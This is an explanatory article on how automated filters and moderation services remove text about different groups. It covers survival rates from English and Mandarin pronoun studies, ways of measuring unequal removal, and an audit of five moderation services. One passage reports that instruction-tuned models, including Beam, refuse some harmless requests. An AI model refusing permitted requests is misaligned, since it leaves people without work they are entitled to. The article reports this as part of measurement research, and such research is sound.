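# Do automated filters remove sentences about some groups more often? Survival rates, moderation systems and measured bias

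## How sentences are filtered and how survival is counted

An automated text filter is a rule or model that decides which text to keep and which to remove. Companies filter the web pages they collect to train language models and the text their chatbots write, and researchers filter model output before analysing it. Filtering can remove most of the text. The Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents when it built the training data for its model Olmo 3, and 38.7 billion remained after the first rounds of filtering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report this in *Olmo 3* as a "survival rate of 15.1%".

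Filtering can change the makeup of a set of sentences. A filter may remove sentences about women more often than sentences about men, or sentences beginning with "We" more often than those beginning with "They". The difference might be bias in the filter, an incidental effect of sentence length, or a fair response to sentences that really were worse. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which filter removed the sentences and what it tests for.

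### Where a sentence can disappear

Suppose a school's website contains the sentence "They are nurses who teach sex education". A company gathering training data downloads the page and runs it through a series of filters. If a filter removes the page, the model never learns from the sentence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that after Reflection AI deleted duplicates from its English, science, maths and code pages, hand-built rules dropped 63% of the remaining text, and trained classifiers then dropped half of the rest.

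When a user later asks a model to write something similar, the type of model matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next word, so if it is given "They are", it continues the sentence. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, using examples and preferences that people supplied. Developers can make several tuned models from the same base. For example, the Allen Institute used the Olmo 3 base to make an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first. Almost all commercial chatbots are instruction-tuned.

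Instruction-tuned models sometimes refuse to write about a group, and a count of removed sentences misses these refusals because there is no sentence to remove. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese models. The tuned ones often refused a bare opening such as "They are" or asked what the user wanted, so the researchers put a neutral sentence before each request to get an answer. Models can also refuse harmless requests. In Reflection AI's safety tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages across categories of harm, so the harmless requests were probably on sensitive subjects and the compliance rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

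If the model writes the sentence, the operator may check it before the user sees it. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a final filtering step in which software flags and removes text with no human review. A moderation filter removes sentences it classifies as hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted.

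Finally, researchers may remove a sentence when they clean a dataset. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". They removed every sentence with fewer than ten characters or five words, then filtered for 5-gram overlap, which occurs when two sentences share five consecutive words. These filters generally removed between 40% and 70% of the raw sentences. The sentence about the nurses passes the length test because it has seven words, but "They are nurses" is too short. If the dataset already held "They are nurses who teach evening classes", the shared opening would count as overlap.

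Liu and colleagues applied nearly the same rule to Chinese and published the share of sentences that survived it for We, They and the feminine They, a written form used only for groups of women. Those figures therefore show the effect of a length and repetition rule, not a moderation filter.

### What each kind of filter checks

Length and repetition rules are quality filters that count characters, words, symbols and repeated runs of text. They remove text for being short or repetitive, regardless of its meaning. Such rules account for most removals from training data. For Olmo 3, length rules removed about 40% of the starting documents, symbol rules 22% and repetition rules 12.5%, while checking web addresses against a list of banned words and sites removed less than 1%.

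A rule that ignores meaning can still remove more text about some subjects than others. Reflection AI checked the technical web text it had decided to keep against a standard set of mechanical rules, which would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of science, code and maths. Nobody designed the rules to target maths, so presumably mathematicians don't write in the form the rules require.

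Engineers also use the word "quality" for trained classifiers that favour text resembling Wikipedia or another admired source. Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, a description of an open training dataset, object that the name hides criteria that are "inherently ideological". These classifiers also do not serve as moderation. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested one that favoured pages popular on Reddit. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that word lists and toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful.

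A word blocklist checks whether a text contains any word on a list. The best-known case is C4, a large collection of web text whose makers dropped every document containing a listed word. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", so the filter would remove the school's whole page. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science or law. What gets removed depends heavily on the list. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a list of slurs over web text, one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

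Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled and give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator removes text that scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more text of every kind. Soldaini and colleagues removed individual sentences that scored above 0.4 on their classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 with Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's unit Jigsaw that defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". Perspective API scores from different years may not be comparable because, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Jigsaw updated the model without version numbers or disclosure. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun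 the many studies that used it.

A guardrail model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. It checks the whole sentence against a written set of harm categories, which differs considerably between models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guardrails. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories drawn from the company's usage policy, MD-Judge has 66, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has an extra label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context. The researchers also ran the guardrails on sentences that had passed two word lists and two toxicity classifiers. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" labels on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the word lists and classifiers don't test for.

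The filters disagreed about one sentence from their sample, which begins "They usually scrape off a tiny bit of the rough skin" and describes the examination of a wart. Neither word list flagged it. The Dolma classifier flagged it as toxic, but the other toxicity classifier did not. Llama Guard and MD-Judge labeled it safe, and Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial, in the category of unethical acts.

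### Counting survival and error

The survival rate is the share of sentences left after filtering, and the removal rate is one minus that. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 sentences beginning "We" and 1,000 beginning "They", and the filter leaves 700 "We" sentences and 800 "They" sentences. The survival rates are 70% and 80%, and the removal rates are 30% and 20%. The survival gap, which is the difference between the survival rates, is 10 percentage points. A moderation filter's flag rate is the share of sentences it marks for removal.

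None of these numbers shows whether a removal was a mistake. That takes a separate judgement, normally from people, about which sentences deserved to go. A false positive is an acceptable sentence that the filter flags; the false positive rate is the share of acceptable sentences that it flags. A false negative is a sentence that deserved flagging and escaped; the false negative rate is the share of deserving sentences that escape. Here are three invented groups, with 1,000 sentences about each:

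| Group | Deserve removal | Of these, flagged | Acceptable | Of these, flagged | Removal rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 270 | 700 | 35 | 30.5% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 90 | 900 | 45 | 13.5% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 300 | 30 | 700 | 105 | 13.5% | 15% | 90% |

Groups A and B have a survival gap of 17 points, yet the filter makes errors at exactly the same rates for both. People simply wrote more hateful sentences about A. Groups B and C have no survival gap at all, and the filter treats C far worse: it flags acceptable sentences about C three times as often and lets nine in ten of the hateful ones through. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of a group's sentences that deserve removal, then

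removal rate = *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

A removal rate combines three unknowns that a single number cannot separate. Proebsting and colleagues therefore calculate a false positive rate for each group, using only text that people had judged acceptable. A marginalised group may well attract more hate speech, but using only acceptable text prevents this from distorting the comparison.

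Dodge and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These are removal rates, which don't show how many removals were mistaken. The researchers also read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. These percentages measure mistakes, but they are not false positive rates, because they are shares of the removed documents rather than of the acceptable ones. The two measures can differ widely. In the invented table, the false positive rate was 5% for both groups, but 11% of the removals for group A and 33% of those for group B were mistaken.

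The filters' decisions are open to dispute. Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators read 500 sentences, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by word lists and toxicity classifiers and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. The researchers picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary text. The annotators also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

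Error rates hardly apply to a quality filter. If the rule is to remove very short sentences, deleting a three-word sentence is not an error. The resulting gap in survival rates can still distort the researcher's later measurements, but it is not evidence that a filter flagged the sentences as offensive.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a gap. The odds of removal are the number of sentences removed divided by the number kept, which is 305/695, or 0.44, for group A and 135/865, or 0.16, for group B. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of 2.8, where 1 would mean no difference. A's removal rate is only 2.3 times B's, so an odds ratio of 2.8 does not mean "2.8 times as likely", and the two ratios differ more as removal becomes more common. Hu and colleagues confuse the two when they write that "We are" sentences were "93% more likely" to be positive than "They are" sentences.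 The number comes from a logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios, so it means that the odds were 1.93 times as high.

### Three explanations for unequal survival

If sentences about one group survive less often than sentences about another, the filter may be reacting to the group itself. A classifier trained on text where "gay" appears mostly in insults may score "I'm gay" as an insult, which would give acceptable sentences about that group a high false positive rate. If this is right, changing only the group's name in a sentence should change the filter's decision. Proebsting and colleagues take this view of commercial moderation services and based a measure of suppressed speech on it.

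Alternatively, the filter may apply the same standard to every group, and the gap may arise because the sentences differ. Models and people write different things about different groups, and some of it is shorter, more repetitive or more hostile. A filter with one standard will then remove unequal shares, as it did with groups A and B. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or vanish when the sentences are identical except for the name.

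Others would say that the hateful text filters leave up does more serious harm than the removals, so counting removals misses the inequality that matters most. They would measure the false negative rate, the share of hateful text that a filter misses, which can't be worked out from survival rates. Proebsting and colleagues concede that their concern with wrongly removed speech is in some tension with this one, since unmoderated hate speech can drive people off a platform. A single filter can also make both errors for the same group, as the one in the table did for group C.

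## Survival rates reported for We, They and the feminine They

Two studies, one in English and one in Mandarin, have published survival rates for each pronoun. Psychologists have found that people tend to speak better of their own group than of others, and both studies tested whether language models do the same. The researchers had models complete ingroup sentences, which begin with "We", and outgroup sentences, which begin with "They", and compared how positive or negative the two sets were. Neither study was about filtering, but both removed fragments and near-copies before scoring the sentences and reported in an appendix what share remained.

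### How the English study filtered its sentences

Hu and colleagues gave most models only the words "We are" or "They are" and let them continue for up to 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chat models handle this prompt badly. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off, so for chat models the researchers supplied a random sentence from C4 as context and asked for a new sentence starting with "We are" or "They are".

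The filter then removed sentences with fewer than ten characters or fewer than five words and tested for 5-gram overlap. A short program can do all of this, and the filter uses no language model. One model, OPT-IML-30B, wrote an obscene insult beginning "They are". At eight words, it was long enough for the filter, and Hu and colleagues print it among their example sentences.

The overlap test is ambiguous because the written rule doesn't say whether to keep the first of two matching sentences. Hu and colleagues list ten random "We are" sentences generated from a simpler request without added context. All ten pass the length test, and four contain the phrase "any challenge that comes our way". A program that compares each sentence only with those it has already kept will retain six of the ten, a survival rate of 60%. If it instead deletes every sentence that shares five consecutive words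 with any other, it will retain three, or 30%. Presumably the researchers ran the same code on both pronouns, so the comparison between "We" and "They" is more reliable than either rate alone.

### "We" survives less often in English

The preprint lists survival rates for 60 models. Six of them answered both kinds of prompt, which makes 66 comparisons, and "We" sentences survived less often than "They" sentences in every one. With the bare prompt the gap ranged from 4.0 to 32.4 percentage points, with a median of 12.1. With the context prompt it ranged from 0.2 to 34.0, with a median of 18.8. These rows include the extremes:

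| Model | Prompt | We | They | Survival gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Bare | 40.4% | 44.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | Bare | 75.8% | 81.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-2 124M | Bare | 40.4% | 55.5% | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Bare | 30.8% | 54.9% | 24.1 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | Bare | 8.2% | 40.6% | 32.4 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | With context | 56.1% | 71.9% | 15.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | With context | 59.1% | 59.4% | 0.2 |
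| GPT-4 | With context | 61.6% | 84.4% | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | With context | 37.3% | 71.4% | 34.0 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

Jurassic-2 appears twice because its survival rate depends so much on the prompt. The filter kept one in twelve of its "We" sentences when the model had only two words to continue, and more than half when the model had a context sentence. Survival rates therefore reflect both the model and the prompt, and the rates in the two halves of the table are not comparable with each other.

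Hu and colleagues interpret the survival rate as a measure of how varied a model's sentences are, which would mean that models have fewer ways of continuing "We are" than "They are". The sampling procedure could have exaggerated the difference. The researchers kept generating until they had at least 1,000 usable sentences for each pronoun, so a pronoun with low survival may have needed a larger pool, where each sentence has more others to overlap with. This probably does not explain GPT-4's gap, because its two pools appear to have been the same size. The preprint lists its rates as 61.60000% and 84.43333%, which are exactly what 1,848 and 2,533 sentences out of 3,000 would give.

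Hu and colleagues ran the same filter over human-written "We are" and "They are" sentences from four collections of web text, but their survival tables list only models, so the tables don't show whether people's sentences have the same gap.

The peer-reviewed version, which Hu and colleagues published online in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, covers 77 models instead of 56. The filter rule, the minimum of 1,000 sentences and the general removal rate of 40% to 70% are unchanged. That range describes a typical model, but the filter removed 92% of Jurassic-2's "We" sentences under the bare prompt and 16% of GPT-4's "They" sentences.

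### A third pronoun in Mandarin

Written Mandarin, unlike English, has two forms of "they", both pronounced *tāmen*. Writers use 他们, the default, for mixed groups and groups whose gender they don't specify, and 她们 only for women. Liu and colleagues used this distinction to compare three sets of sentences, which start with We (我们), the default They and the feminine They respectively.

The study used eight openings for each pronoun, 24 in all, such as "They are", "They usually", "Their way is" and "They believe". It tested five base models and five instruction-tuned models. For the tuned models, it lists four openings per pronoun, and the neutral context sentences for every pronoun came from the same set of Chinese web text. The study kept only the first sentence of each reply.

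Their filter used the same limits (ten Chinese characters and five words) and the same overlap test. Chinese is written without spaces, so they used a program called jieba to split the text into words. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to judge sentiment and Perspective API to score toxicity, but only on sentences that had survived the filter.

These limits have a different effect in Chinese. Almost every five-word English sentence has at least ten characters, so the character limit hardly matters in English. But a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a letter. One example that Liu and colleagues gave their sentiment classifier means "They are hesitant and lost". The English sentence passes both limits, but the Chinese one has nine characters, not counting punctuation, and fails. The Mandarin filter may therefore remove complete, ordinary sentences that an English filter would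 keep, so the survival rates of the two studies should not be compared directly.

In the Mandarin study, the choice of pronoun doesn't affect whether a sentence meets the length limit, because 我们, 他们 and 她们 each have two characters. Any difference in survival has to come from what the models wrote after the pronoun.

The rates below come from Liu and colleagues. The last column shows the default rate minus the feminine rate, with an approximate 95% confidence interval calculated assuming 2,000 sentences per pronoun.

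| Model | Type | We | Default They | Feminine They | Default minus feminine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 60.5% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 0.6 (−2.3 to 3.5) |
| Qwen-7B | Base | 85.5% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 1.4 (−0.6 to 3.4) |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | Base | 62.8% | 69.5% | 63.4% | 6.1 (3.2 to 9.0) |
| GLM-4-9B-HF | Base | 57.6% | 72.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 (0.0 to 5.6) |
| Yi-1.5-6B | Base | 65.5% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 5.1 (2.3 to 7.9) |
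| Qwen3-8B | Tuned | 15.0% | 22.9% | 17.7% | 5.2 (2.7 to 7.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned, API | 83.7% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K | Tuned, API | 87.2% | 89.7% | 84.7% | 5.0 (2.9 to 7.1) |
| Qwen-Plus | Tuned, API | 79.8% | 81.7% | 69.9% | 11.8 (9.2 to 14.4) |
| Hunyuan-Standard | Tuned, API | 76.3% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 5.9 (3.3 to 8.5) |

"API" marks the models that the researchers reached through the developer's online service. The other six have publicly available weights.

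The feminine plural survives less often than the default plural in all ten models, by 0.6 to 11.8 points and by 5.0 on average. "We" also survives less often than the default plural in all ten, by 0.9 to 14.6 points and by 5.8 on average, and it has the lowest rate of the three in six models (the five base models and Qwen3-8B). Both gaps are the same kind of number from the same rule, so the feminine gap is no better evidence of prejudice than the "We" gap, which nobody would read as prejudice against "us". This matters because the feminine gap is the finding most likely to be quoted as evidence that filters remove sentences about women.

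The feminine plural has the lowest survival rate only in DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE, Qwen-Plus and Hunyuan, the four models accessed through an API. The survival rates can't show whether the companies' own moderation caused this, although an online service can block or replace an answer before the customer receives it. If a service had returned the same stock refusal many times, the overlap rule would have removed the copies, and they would be indistinguishable in the table from other repetitive text. All four models are also instruction-tuned, which could explain the pattern instead. Qwen3-8B, the only tuned model that the researchers did not access through an API, is a poor comparison because its rates are so low for every pronoun.

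A second copy of the table has identical figures but labels the default plural, 他们, "male they". That label is misleading because 他们 also covers mixed groups and groups of unstated gender. The study therefore compares women with people in general and has no rate for men.

Liu and colleagues published the paper in July 2026 in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, a conference volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its abstract describes the same ten models and two forms of "They". The survival rates here are from the May 2026 revision of the preprint.

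### The choice of measure changes the ranking

Qwen-Plus has the largest feminine gap in the table, at 11.8 points. Qwen3-8B has a gap of 5.2 points, less than half as large. Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them can reverse the order:

| | Qwen-Plus | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default They: kept / removed | 81.7% / 18.3% | 22.9% / 77.1% |
| Feminine They: kept / removed | 69.9% / 30.1% | 17.7% / 82.3% |
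| Survival gap | 11.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Survival ratio (feminine ÷ default) | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Removal ratio (feminine ÷ default) | 1.64 | 1.07 |
| Odds ratio for removal | 1.92 | 1.38 |

Qwen3-8B has the larger gap by the survival ratio, with only 77 feminine sentences surviving for every 100 default ones, against 86 for Qwen-Plus. But Qwen-Plus has a much larger gap by the removal ratio. The filter removed its feminine sentences 1.64 times as often as its default ones, while the two removal rates for Qwen3-8B are nearly equal. Both ratios are correctly calculated from the same four numbers, so a report could accurately state that the filter "removes 64% more" of Qwen-Plus's sentences about women or that it "keeps 14% fewer", and give readers quite different impressions.

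The reversal happens because the two models remove such different shares of the default sentences. If a filter removes 77% of them, its removal ratio can't exceed 1.3, even if it removes every feminine sentence. A modest gap produces a large ratio when a filter removes very little. ERNIE's gap is 5.0 points, slightly smaller than Qwen3-8B's, but its removal ratio is 1.49 because it removes only 10.3% of the default sentences and 15.3% of the feminine ones.

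Which measure to use depends on the question. A researcher who needs 1,000 usable sentences about women needs the survival ratio. At the published rates, Qwen3-8B would have to write about 5,650 feminine sentences to yield 1,000, compared with 4,370 default ones, or 29% more. Qwen-Plus would have to write 17% more. Someone who wants to know how unevenly removal falls on two groups will usually want the removal ratio. Unlike the other two measures, the odds ratio ranks the models the same way whether one counts survivals or removals, because switching between them only inverts the ratio. It is also the hardest to put into words. The safest practice is to print both survival rates, as Liu and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

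### How many sentences are behind the percentages?

Liu and colleagues give rates without the number of sentences behind each one, so nobody can calculate exact confidence intervals from the table. The intervals above assume *n* = 2,000 sentences per pronoun. For two survival rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin on the gap is then roughly

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

For Qwen-Plus, the interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the 11.8-point gap. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The intervals for six other models are also clearly above zero. The interval for GLM-4 just reaches zero, and the gaps for Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base are small enough to be sampling noise.

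On the same assumption, the order of the two lower pronouns is less certain than the six-to-four split among models makes it look. "We" and the feminine "They" differ by only 0.6 points in Baichuan2 and by 1.5 in Qwen-7B and Hunyuan, all within the margin of error. A second run could reverse the order in any of these three models.

All ten models favour the same form of "They", which would happen about once in 512 tries if each model were equally likely to favour either form. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because four of the ten are Alibaba's Qwen models, which probably share much of their training text.

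The formula also treats the sentences as independent, which isn't quite true under an overlap rule, because whether one sentence survives depends on which others are in the pool. The intervals are therefore a rough guide, even if 2,000 is the right number.

The table's figure of 2,000 sentences per pronoun may well be too low. The paper describes sampling 2,000 continuations for each opening, not for each pronoun. A base model with eight openings per pronoun would then have written 16,000 sentences for each pronoun, and a tuned model with four openings would have written 8,000. The margins would shrink to about a third of those in the table for base models and half for tuned models. GLM-4 and Qwen-7B would then have clear gaps, and only the 0.6-point gap for Qwen3-8B-Base would remain in doubt.

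However, Liu and colleagues report 297,600 responses, which does not match that description. At 2,000 responses per opening, five base models with 24 openings would produce 240,000 and five tuned models with 12 openings would produce 120,000, for a total of 360,000. That excludes the separate experiment that names 240 social groups, for which they report 144,000 completions (12 templates × 50 continuations × 240 groups). If the tuned models had also completed all 24 openings, the total without that experiment would be 480,000.

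Dropping some models or openings does not explain the total of 297,600. Every batch in the description, including the 144,000, is a multiple of 2,000, so any sum of them must be too, but 297,600 is 148.8 times 2,000. Either a stated batch size or the total is wrong, or the total counts something other than raw responses. This is no reason to distrust the percentages, which the researchers could have calculated correctly from whatever they collected. However, any statement about their precision, including the intervals above, depends on a guess about *n*.

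The text accompanying the table contains a smaller error. Liu and colleagues write that low survival is concentrated in Qwen3-8B and that the other tuned models retain "between 74.8% and 89.7%" of their sentences. The lower figure is Hunyuan's rate for the feminine plural. The range should start at 69.9%, Qwen-Plus's rate for the feminine plural, which accounts for the largest feminine gap in the study.

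The researchers use the range to argue that filtering in one low-survival model is unlikely to have produced their main results, since "We" and "They" also differ in models that kept most of their sentences. That argument still holds after the correction, because 69.9% is far above Qwen3-8B's 15% to 23%. But it concerns only one unusual model. With the full range, readers would also see that a model with generally high survival lost 30% of its feminine sentences and 18% of its default ones, and similarly unequal losses appear throughout the table.

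## The case that moderation filters react to the mention of a group

Moderation filters classify sentences by their content, unlike the length and repetition rules behind the published survival rates. If a filter's training examples mention a group mostly in abusive text, it may flag a harmless sentence for mentioning that group.

According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI's moderation models may suffer from "counterfactual bias towards certain demographic attributes", which means that changing only the group in a sentence can change the result. To reduce the bias, OpenAI wrote training sentences from templates such as "X is selfish". It labelled the sentence hateful if X was a group, such as Latinos, and safe if X was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to an earlier model's training data raised its score for detecting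 hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, but that score does not measure bias. In OpenAI's example, only the group's name separates the hateful sentence from the safe one, so a model could classify such sentences correctly and still flag harmless sentences about Latinos.

Proebsting and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how often such mistakes happen. They ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation services and compared the errors for nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, and people with disabilities.

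### Five services and two pools of text

Two of the services, Perspective and Google's text moderation, return only scores. The other three, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Claude 3 Haiku, return a yes-or-no flag, and OpenAI's also returns scores. Claude 3 Haiku is a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and the researchers turned it into a filter with a short sample prompt that Anthropic had published. The prompt told Claude to block explicit sexual content, "harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories", and text that promoted violence, illegal activities or hate speech, and to allow most other things.

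The texts came from seven datasets, which the researchers grouped into two pools. The first contains 543,859 short texts of the kind moderators have always dealt with: online comments, tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum and short template phrases. The second contains 23,722 longer texts. The researchers call it "generative AI" data, but language models did not write most of it, and "comments" and "stories" are more accurate names for the two pools. More than nine tenths of the second pool consists of summaries of films and television episodes from Wikipedia, IMDb and The Movie Database, which the researchers chose because people increasingly use chatbots to write stories. The rest is 1,680 texts that OpenAI released for testing moderation.

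Counting only errors on acceptable text keeps hate speech about a group from distorting the comparison. It also lets the audit use films' existing age ratings instead of paying people to label thousands of film summaries, which is expensive. If a film is suitable for 13-year-olds, a summary of it should be too. But the summary of a very violent film can be quite mild, so age ratings can identify text that should pass but not text that should be removed. That is enough to calculate a false positive rate, but the audit cannot show whether a service that rarely flags acceptable text about a group also misses hateful text about it.

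### The speech suppression ratio

For each group, the researchers calculated

speech suppression ratio = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts.

A ratio of 1 means that the filter wrongly flags acceptable texts about a group at its usual rate. The Claude-based filter wrongly flagged 113 of the acceptable story texts about men (24.7%), compared with 8.3% of all acceptable story texts. The ratio of these rates is 2.96 (using unrounded figures), so the filter was about three times as likely to flag an acceptable story text about men as an acceptable story text overall.

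Proebsting and colleagues preferred a ratio to a difference because a ratio shows disparities even when errors are rare. But as with survival rates, a ratio can make a small gap look larger than a big one. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 16% of the story texts about men and 3% of all story texts, a gap of 13 percentage points and a ratio of 5.05. In the largest set of comments, the Claude-based filter wrongly flagged about 63% of comments about white people and 32% of all comments, a gap of 31 points but a ratio of only 1.96.

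The paper gives the Claude-based filter's overall false positive rate on comments as 0.6, which can't be right. It also reports that the rate for comments about white people is 1.97 times the overall rate, which would make it 118%. In the audit's first preprint, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) put the filter's rate across all the data at 0.30, which fits the published counts.

For services that return scores, the researchers took each text's highest score in any category and divided the median for texts about the group by the median for all acceptable texts. This ratio can differ from one based on flags, because a typical text about a group can score low while unusually many texts about it score high enough for removal. OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags. For comments about LGBT people, its ratio is 0.68 by scores, which counts as favouring them, but 1.35 by flags, which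 counts as suppressing them.

### Every service had a worst-affected group

These are the highest ratios for each service in each pool:

| Service | Comments: group | Ratio | Stories: group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian | 1.20 | Non-Christian | 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT | 1.58 | Men | 1.22 |
| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian | 3.26 | Women | 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
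| Llama Guard 2 (flags) | White | 2.33 | Non-Christian | 2.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (flags) | White | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |

Picking the worst of nine groups will produce some ratios above 1 even if the filter is fair, especially when the counts are small. In one set of television summaries, Christians have a ratio of 78 because OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged a single text about them. The pooled figures in the table are much more reliable. The smallest count behind any of the flag ratios is 36 wrongly flagged texts, for Llama Guard and non-Christian stories, where the 95% confidence interval is 1.67 to 3.06.

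Perspective did best. Its maker, Jigsaw, has worked on this kind of bias for years, and Proebsting and colleagues take the result as a sign that other companies could reduce it too. Perspective may have had an advantage on the comments, since Jigsaw created the two largest datasets in that pool, but it also did well on the stories, which came from other sources. Its ratios compare median scores, so they can't show how many acceptable texts about each group an operator would have removed.

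The strongest evidence for this view comes from the largest dataset, 445,293 online comments. People labelled both the toxicity of the comments and the groups they mentioned, so the result doesn't depend on film ratings or automatic tagging. OpenAI's filter flagged 12,663 of the 24,955 acceptable comments about non-Christian religions (51%), compared with about 22% of all acceptable comments.

One comment can mention several groups, so a wrongly flagged comment about Muslim women raises the ratio for both women and non-Christians. To separate these effects, the researchers ran regressions that estimate the effect of each group while holding constant the other groups mentioned, the length of the text, the pool it came from and whether a slur or slang term identified the group. Mentioning a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4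 for Llama Guard. It also raised the scores that OpenAI, Perspective and Google gave to acceptable text. Non-Christians were the only group with a higher error rate or score on all five services.

The result for Google is much weaker than the rest. A mention of a non-Christian religion raised Google's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a mention of Christianity raised it by 0.31. Google's service has categories for subjects, such as health, politics, finance and "religion and belief", as well as for offences. A film about a rabbi should score high in the religion category, and the researchers' method counts that score against Google as if it marked the content as offensive. This probably explains much of the 3.58 ratio in the table. An operator who cared only about insults and violence could ignore the religion score.

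### Men and white people are over-flagged too

It would be natural to expect marginalised groups to lose the most. The ratios for the three services that return flags do not show this:

| Group | OpenAI, comments | Llama Guard, comments | Claude, comments | OpenAI, stories | Llama Guard, stories | Claude, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 5.05 | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 2.95 | 0.51 | 1.46 |
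| White | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Non-white | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 1.53 |
| Christian | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Non-Christian | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 2.26 |
| Straight | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| LGBT | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.88 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

Non-Christians and men are the only groups with a ratio above 1 in every column. In the comments, all three filters over-flagged text about white people more than text about non-white people, though for Llama Guard the difference is slight. The order is reversed in the stories, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that Proebsting and colleagues treat the two groups as level. Women fared slightly worse than men in the comments and much better in the stories. All three filters wrongly flagged comments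 about disability less often than the average comment.

The expected pattern holds best for religion, where non-Christians have much higher ratios than Christians in all six columns. LGBT people have higher ratios than straight people in every column except OpenAI's filter on stories.

These results are consistent with the idea that filters react to the mention of a group. A filter that had learned to treat any talk of race as a warning sign would over-flag comments about white people and black people alike, and Llama Guard's ratios of 2.33 and 2.27 look much like that. But the results count against the simpler claim that moderation filters silence minorities and leave the majority alone, since the audit also found that the Claude-based filter wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the acceptable stories about men.

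### Filters flag different groups for different reasons

The services that sort text into categories tended to flag acceptable text about disability as self-harm, text about both LGBT and straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. Google's service also gave stories about disability high scores for "health", and Llama Guard flagged stories about men as violent, hateful or sexual.

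Proebsting and colleagues connect these results to stereotypes. Earlier research found that language models associate Muslims with violence, for example, and a filter built on such a model could make the same association. This explanation fits disability and religion better than sexual orientation. The stereotype about sex concerns LGBT people, but the filters also flagged text about straight people as sexual. The filters may react to any talk of sexual orientation. Alternatively, the straight material may really contain more talk of sex, since the researchers identified straight texts by the word "heterosexual" and used romantic comedies as the straight films.

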